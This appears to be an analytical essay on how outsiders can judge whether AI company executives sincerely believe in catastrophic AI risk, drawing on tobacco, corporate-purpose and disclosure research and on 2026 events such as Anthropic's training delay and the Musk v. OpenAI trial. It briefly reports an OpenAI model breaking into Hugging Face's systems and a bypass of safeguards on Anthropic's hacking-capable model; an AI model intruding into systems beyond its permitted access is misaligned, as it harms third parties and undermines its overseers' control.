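The tobacco archives contain more candid documents by more senior people. In January 1954, the major American cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the industry to release millions of pages of internal documents. In one from 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

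In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Federal prosecutors investigated them for perjury but never charged them. Each man had testified about his own belief, so prosecutors would have had to prove what that man believed, and a memo written by someone else 31 years earlier could not prove it. The companies were easier to hold responsible, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had defrauded the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

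### What did the Business Roundtable's members think they were promising?

Bebchuk and Tallarita looked for evidence of executives' beliefs without using leaked documents. In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies, including Amazon's Jeff Bezos, signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group. They committed to delivering value to all their "stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The *Wall Street Journal* called it "a major philosophical shift", according to Fortune (2021).

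A chief executive would normally ask the board of directors before changing the company's purpose. So Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, contacted 173 companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign the statement. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had.

*'Stakeholder' Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), an op-ed that the Shareholder Forum reproduced, argues only that the chief executives "didn't regard the statement as a commitment to make a major change". It accepts that some may have thought their companies already treated stakeholders well. An executive who thought the words were empty would not have consulted the board, and neither would one who sincerely believed he was already doing everything in the statement.

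To see whether anything had changed, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed the documents of more than 130 public companies whose chief executives had signed the statement. Many had updated their governance guidelines in the two years after it, but the updates generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most kept language that put shareholders first. When shareholders formally proposed changes to put the statement into effect, most of the companies replied that signing it had not required any. Board Agenda (2021) quotes their conclusion that the statement "did not represent a meaningful commitment".

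There are several arguments in the signatories' defense. Most of the companies that Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted never answered the question about boards, although a company whose board had approved the statement would have had more reason than most to answer. Chief executives routinely make public statements without a board vote. A company can also raise wages or treat suppliers better without amending its governance guidelines, which mainly describe how the board works. And the companies' replies to shareholder proposals are less candid than they look, because a company trying to defeat a proposal has a reason to say that no change is needed.

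These points weaken the claim that the statement achieved nothing. They do much less to weaken the claim about what the signatories thought they were promising, since most of the points amount to the view that signing was not a big step. Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument about motives is weaker. In a 2021 op-ed, they suggest that corporate leaders may use such language to make investors more deferential and to relieve pressure for regulation. That is plausible, but the lack of a board vote is not evidence for it.

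### What investors learn from risk disclosures

Since 2005, American regulators have required listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Critics complain that these descriptions are boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether more specific ones were more useful. They wrote a program to measure how much of each risk section consisted of specific items such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. The stock market reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better.

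*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced. Legally required text can therefore be informative, as long as the law lets companies choose which risks to discuss. The EU Code gives companies less choice because it requires every signatory to cover the same four risks.

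Neither study measures what managers believe. A company's lawyers may add a risk factor because it could protect the company if investors sue. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) discusses this benefit. A long list of risks may therefore be accurate but reflect the legal department's concerns more than the chief executive's.

Voluntary disclosure can be selective in a different way, because it is easier to describe the committee that oversees a risk than to publish a target the company might miss. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler and colleagues (2022) studied companies that had publicly supported a set of international recommendations on reporting climate risk. They trained a language model to sort passages from annual reports under the recommendations' four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.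 They concluded that the companies' support was mostly cheap talk and that the companies mainly reported the information that mattered least financially.

### Executives' own money

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked at when chief executives cashed in their stock options, rather than at what they said. Suppose an executive has the right to buy shares at $50 and the market price is $100. He can make $50 a share today. His salary, reputation and other shares depend on the same company, so a cautious person would usually take the money and invest it elsewhere. If he waits until the options are about to expire, he probably expects the price to keep rising.

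In papers published in 2005 and 2008, Malmendier and Tate applied this reasoning to 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They found that executives who held their options too long had about 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than other executives. On average, these executives gained nothing by waiting, compared with cashing in and buying a fund that tracked the stock market. Malmendier and Tate therefore interpreted the delay as overconfidence, rather than as a sign that the executives knew good news that the market didn't.

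An executive's decision to hold or sell his company's shares is the most direct measure of his own beliefs in any of these studies. He made the decision himself, without a policy team, and a mistake cost him money. But it measures his belief about the share price. An AI executive who expected a catastrophe in ten years might still hold his shares because their price could rise a lot before then. He might also sell for an unrelated reason, such as buying a house.

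### Which methods would work on AI companies?

The question about boards would be the easiest to copy. A researcher could ask Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether their directors voted on the first version of each framework, and whether executives' bonuses or the duties of board committees changed afterwards. A vote in 2024 or 2025 would suggest that the company's leaders regarded the framework as a real constraint. By 2026 California could penalise a company for breaking its framework, so a vote that year would be weaker evidence, because a careful lawyer might have recommended holding it.

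Measuring specificity would also work, especially on successive versions of the same framework. A program could quickly show whether names, numbers and deadlines had disappeared. A person would need to check the results, because the program would also give a very high score to Amazon's long description of its encryption standards.

The Exxon method is harder to apply to AI companies. Outsiders have few of their private records, and AI has no equivalent of the IPCC's conclusions, which Supran and Oreskes needed to decide when doubt stopped being reasonable. Experts still disagree widely about loss of control, so an AI executive who doubts it in public isn't contradicting a settled finding.

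No one can yet score AI companies' forecasts of catastrophe the way Supran and colleagues scored Exxon's forecasts of warming. A decade without a disaster would not refute an executive who had put the chance of one at 5%. The EU Code provides a partial exception by requiring companies to estimate when their models will exceed their current risk tier. Anyone who could see those dates could check them within a few years. As with Exxon, accurate forecasts would show what the company's forecasters knew, but not whether the chief executive agreed with them.

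Exxon publicly doubted a danger that its own scientists had studied, whereas AI companies describe AI's dangers in their public documents, though some of their leaders play them down elsewhere. Exxon's internal memos were convincing partly because they admitted something inconvenient and weren't written for the public. An admission in an AI framework is public and may please regulators or recruits. Private records could show that the leaders were less worried than the framework implies, or more worried, and a researcher shouldn't assume either.

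The Exxon and tobacco cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders obtained the files of companies they already suspected of lying. Suppose 10 out of 100 companies mislead the public about a danger, and lawsuits open the archives of eight of those 10 but only two of the other 90. Then 80% of the open archives would reveal deception, even though only 10% of the companies had misled the public. Someone who judged AI companies by those archives would expect, without good reason, that most of them are hiding something.

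## What other evidence is there of what executives believe?

Outsiders were able to read some of the AI industry's private files in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. Other evidence includes a news report that Amazon's chief executive privately warned the US government about Anthropic's models, Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run, and statements that executives signed in their own names.

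One way to rank this evidence is by how much an executive would have to give up to produce it without holding the belief it seems to express.

| Evidence | What an insincere executive would lose | Case |
|---|---|---|
| An act that gives something up | Whatever the act costs | Anthropic's delayed training run |
| Sworn testimony | Possibly his liberty, if prosecutors can prove he lied | *Musk v. OpenAI* |
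| A private message to colleagues | Good decisions by people he depends on | Microsoft's emails about OpenAI |
| A private warning to officials | Their trust, if they find the warning was empty | Andy Jassy on Anthropic's models |
| A signature on a public statement | Some embarrassment | Kevin Scott on extinction |

The ranking does not account for relevance. An executive can be completely honest in an email about cloud computing and reveal nothing about whether he fears losing control of a model. A statement he signed can address that risk directly, even though signing it may have required almost no sacrifice.

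### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

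It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect, with the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run, but its other research continued.

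If each day of lead over its rivals is worth $50 million to Anthropic, a six-week slip in its whole schedule costs $2.1 billion. If the continuing research recovers all but three of those days, the delay costs $150 million. An executive who wasn't worried might spend $150 million on a reputation for caution, but would be much less likely to spend $2.1 billion. Lifland's estimate doesn't settle which figure is closer to the real cost, because it is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not when Anthropic has something new to sell.

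The delay would have benefited even a company that didn't fear catastrophe. Better security protects a very valuable trade secret from thieves. Anthropic had completed its IPO 11 days before the announcement, so the news couldn't reduce the $81 billion it raised. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. ABC News doesn't give a reason for the rise, but the news evidently didn't hurt the share price much.

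Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would be risky because somebody inside the company would probably expose it. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic has started to allow, could check the schedule from before the announcement to see whether a delay was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had asked for something like this in September. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

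Amodei also made a promise that may require a larger sacrifice: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Whether Anthropic keeps the 14-day rule once it starts to hurt the company will therefore be better evidence of what its executives believe than the six-week delay. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, which makes it easy to drop.

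Even if both measures are expensive, they are consistent with several levels of worry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to make it safer. If so, Amodei would say the risks were preventable almost regardless of what he believed, so readers can't learn much about his beliefs from the statement.

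Critics think someone who took the danger seriously would do far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day rule to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. If Häggström is right about the danger, this is a strong objection to the policy, but it is a weaker objection to Amodei's sincerity, because a very worried person might still refuse to stop alone. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and only a 60% chance if a rival does. Leaving the race to the rival would then make disaster more likely.

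OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Almost any chief executive would stop to investigate after such a breach, so OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of what executives believe than a voluntary delay by Anthropic.

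### Why Microsoft invested in OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it as a charity, accused its leaders of turning it into a business for their own benefit and Microsoft of helping them. The trial in Oakland, California, made public years of emails between Microsoft's senior executives.

Most of them are about competition. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, and noticed that Amazon's cloud division had "sneaked in". By early 2018 his executives were unimpressed with OpenAI but afraid of losing it to Amazon. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer to explain why he wanted to invest (GeekWire).

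In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, provide the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up more powerful than IBM. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire.

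These emails and memos are good evidence of Microsoft's motives. The executives wrote them years before the trial, to colleagues who would act on them, and giving a false reason for spending a billion dollars could have led to an expensive mistake. The documents also differ from what Microsoft said in public. When the two companies announced the first investment in July 2019, Nadella emphasised keeping safety at the centre of the partnership.

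The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* goes further and says that Nadella "was not writing about advancing AI safety". That is true of the IBM email, but the email reveals very little about what he thought of the risks. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support a claim about a charity, so they wanted emails about money and control. An email in which Nadella worried about dangerous AI would have made Microsoft look more conscientious, so they had no reason to use it.

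The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also kept the subject out as far as she could. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that she told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. She also ruled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk's side, could not talk about a catastrophic or extinction event, according to The Mendocino Voice.

The absence of a private email from Nadella about catastrophic risk is only weak evidence that he never wrote one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance he wrote privately about the subject in those years, and a 5% chance that such an email would surface in this trial if he did. Not seeing one should lower the reader's estimate from 30% to about 29%.

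Microsoft's lawyers are a partial exception, because an email showing that Nadella had invested to make AI safer might have helped their case. But their main defence was that Microsoft had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances, which they could argue without proving good motives.

At least one exhibit does mention the danger of AI. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, told colleagues about a call with OpenAI, which was then training AI to beat people at a video game. Horvitz suspected that the project came partly from Musk's wish to show "why we should all be concerned about the power of AI". He had instead proposed working on AI that extends human intellect. He didn't say whether he shared Musk's concern.

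### What the witnesses said under oath

Scott's 2018 email to Nadella deserves more weight than his later explanation of it under oath. In the email, he asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans for a commercial arm, since he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become "a closed, for profit thing". In court, according to GeekWire, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to make such a deal, not raising bigger questions about its mission. This may be exactly what he meant, but he wrote the email before anybody was suing Microsoft, his employer, and gave the explanation when the company was a defendant.

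In cross-examination, Altman was first asked whether he was completely trustworthy. He replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). As with the tobacco executives' testimony about nicotine, it would be very hard to prove that this answer was perjury.

Musk made the most direct sworn statement about risk. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his own company, xAI, also had that risk, he said yes (Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). The answer was bad for xAI but helped his lawsuit, because a claim that the profit motive was dangerous only at OpenAI would have been hard to defend. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's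 lawyer spent hours implying that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever somebody else was in charge.

### Jassy's reported warning

In June 2026 Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, the model it had held back because of its hacking abilities. Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two latest models, and the company shut both down worldwide. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology leaders had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on one unnamed source and that Amazon would not confirm.

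If the report is right, Jassy acted against some of Amazon's interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so a shutdown would cost Amazon money. An executive with that much at stake would normally complain to Anthropic rather than to the government.

Amazon also had reasons to speak up. It develops its own models, and its cloud division had recently begun offering OpenAI's, so some customers who lost access to Anthropic's models could have bought others from Amazon. Hackers with a better tool would threaten the computers that Amazon runs for its customers. The government is one of those customers, and it would have been displeased to learn later that Amazon had known about a weakness and not reported it.

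The warning looks more like concern than an attack on a competitor, because Amazon's models were probably not good enough to gain much from Anthropic's absence. But nobody has published what Jassy said. He may have described one technical flaw in answer to an official's question, or he may have urged the government to act. Either way, the warning was about hackers misusing a model that was already on sale, so it doesn't show whether he worries that people could lose control of AI.

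Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the method of bypassing its safeguard had exposed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If Sacks's account is accurate, Amodei, who warns about catastrophe more than most chief executives, resisted withdrawing a model over a risk that worried Jassy, who rarely talks about catastrophe.

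### Who signed the extinction statement?

Scott signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, as did Horvitz. Nadella did not. The next month he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", as Garrison Lovely, a journalist, recounts in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

Google was divided in a similar way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the statement, as did Shane Legg, his co-founder, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not sign, although he had told a television interviewer a month earlier that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. At Amazon, neither Jassy nor the chairman, Jeff Bezos, signed.

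A missing signature is weak evidence. Jassy may never have seen the statement, and a chief executive's lawyers might advise against signing something that a plaintiff could quote. The signatures are more informative, especially Scott's, because he put his name and job title to a concern that his chief executive did not publicly share. But they don't show how likely he thought extinction was or how soon he thought it might happen, and the statement didn't require Microsoft to do anything.

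In a later and more definite statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders signed. Signing could annoy an employer that wants to move faster, so it carried a little more risk than signing the 2023 sentence. But the statement asked for the means to slow down later and didn't commit anyone to slowing down, so someone who thought the tools would never be necessary could also have signed.

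### Is talk of extinction a form of marketing?

Many people think these warnings should count for little. Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Tobacco companies played down present harms by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he writes, distract from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes by talking about future ones. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them stopped development. He thinks talk of extinction helped the companies by making current problems seem small and by presenting the companies as the only ones able to control what they had built.

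Altman made a narrower accusation against a competitor. Amodei had repeated his warning that AI could cause a serious employment crisis just as Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it. Altman called this "fear-based marketing" (Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*). Altman had signed the extinction statement himself three years earlier.

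Lovely answered an earlier version of the argument around the end of 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, the leaders of the largest ones should promote it most. But when he collected their statements, he found that Musk was the only current Big Tech leader who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. In his 2024 letter to shareholders, Jassy praised the benefits of AI and didn't mention extinction. Bezos had said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven.

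The two views predict different things.

| | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| When they begin | When the company needs money or attention | Before there is anything to sell |
| What executives ask governments for | Nothing that would soon restrict their own companies | Rules that bind their own companies too |
| What they say in private | Less alarm than in public | At least as much alarm as in public |
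| When warnings become bad for business | They stop | They continue |

Executives' early statements and research mostly support the view that their concern about AI risk is sincere. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was doing research on AI risks by 2016, several years before he co-founded Anthropic.

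The executives' demands have changed. The 2023 statement contained no specific demands, which fits Kayser-Bril's account quite well. But in November 2026, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training or release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Kayser-Bril could reply that strict rules also keep smaller competitors out. That would be a reasonable suspicion, but it is a different argument from his claim that the warnings are meant to prevent regulation.

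The little private evidence that exists doesn't support the marketing theory. An employee of one leading AI company told Lovely that he had discussed the founders' motives "in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. If the report about Jassy is true, he was more worried in private than in his public letters, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The trial might have provided much better evidence if the judge had allowed the subject.

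Lovely shows that Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and that by 2024 he published an essay about the future of AI without mentioning extinction. This suggests that commercial success gives executives a reason to play the risk down, which counts against the marketing theory. It also suggests that Altman's public statements partly follow his company's needs, which is a reason not to take them at face value. By July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, he was saying that the industry might have to limit the pace of development.

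The warnings don't seem to be working very well as advertising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes AI companies as panicking about public hostility after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused them of gambling with people's lives. The head of Anthropic's alignment research, who still works there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and estimated the chance at over 10% within a decade. Members of Congress from both parties responded by calling for new rules. This doesn't prove that nobody intended the warnings as advertising, since a strategy can fail.

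Some critics have made predictions that outsiders can check. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told a reporter that he didn't think this was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Five months later Amodei announced the delay. Whether this counts against Giansiracusa depends on whether the delay set Anthropic back six weeks or three days.

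Lovely's argument works better against claims of an industry-wide conspiracy than against the suspicion that particular companies exaggerate. Anthropic markets itself as the careful maker of very powerful models, so warnings may help it recruit staff and win customers. Microsoft sells software to cautious businesses, and its executives gain much less from mentioning extinction. Scott's signature is therefore better evidence of belief than Amodei's on the same sentence, even if Amodei is more worried.

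### Comparison with Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks

Nadella's 2023 remark that he was not worried fits fairly well with Microsoft's first framework, which set aside long-term and speculative capabilities and had no category for loss of control. But a commenter on Lovely's article quotes a February 2023 interview in which Nadella said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened and that people should begin with uses in which humans are clearly in charge. Microsoft later added a category for loss of control, which would fit that view, although the new laws are enough to explain the addition.

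Scott's signature may be consistent with the first framework, even though he had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority less than two years earlier. The statement he signed doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, so someone who mainly feared engineered pandemics could have signed it and been satisfied with Microsoft's threshold for biological weapons.

The trial emails and the framework cover different subjects, so they neither support nor contradict each other on risk. But the emails help in judging Microsoft's promise to pause. Nadella's fear of becoming the next IBM shows how much he thought Microsoft could lose by falling behind in AI. If he still thinks so, he would expect a long pause to be very expensive, and carrying one out would be strong evidence that Microsoft's leaders believed in the danger. The same fear is also a reason to doubt that they would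 pause.

Amazon's framework lists offensive cyber operations among its three risks, and its promises apply mainly when a model reaches outsiders. Jassy's reported warning was about exactly that situation, which makes it more likely that somebody at the top of the company sees the danger as the framework describes it.

None of this evidence explains why Amazon left loss of control out of its framework. Bezos's dismissal of an AI overlord would be consistent with Amazon's leaders thinking the risk too remote to plan for. But he said it seven years before Amazon published the framework, and he stepped down as chief executive in 2021. Jassy has not signed a statement about losing control of AI, and no public record shows what he thinks about it.
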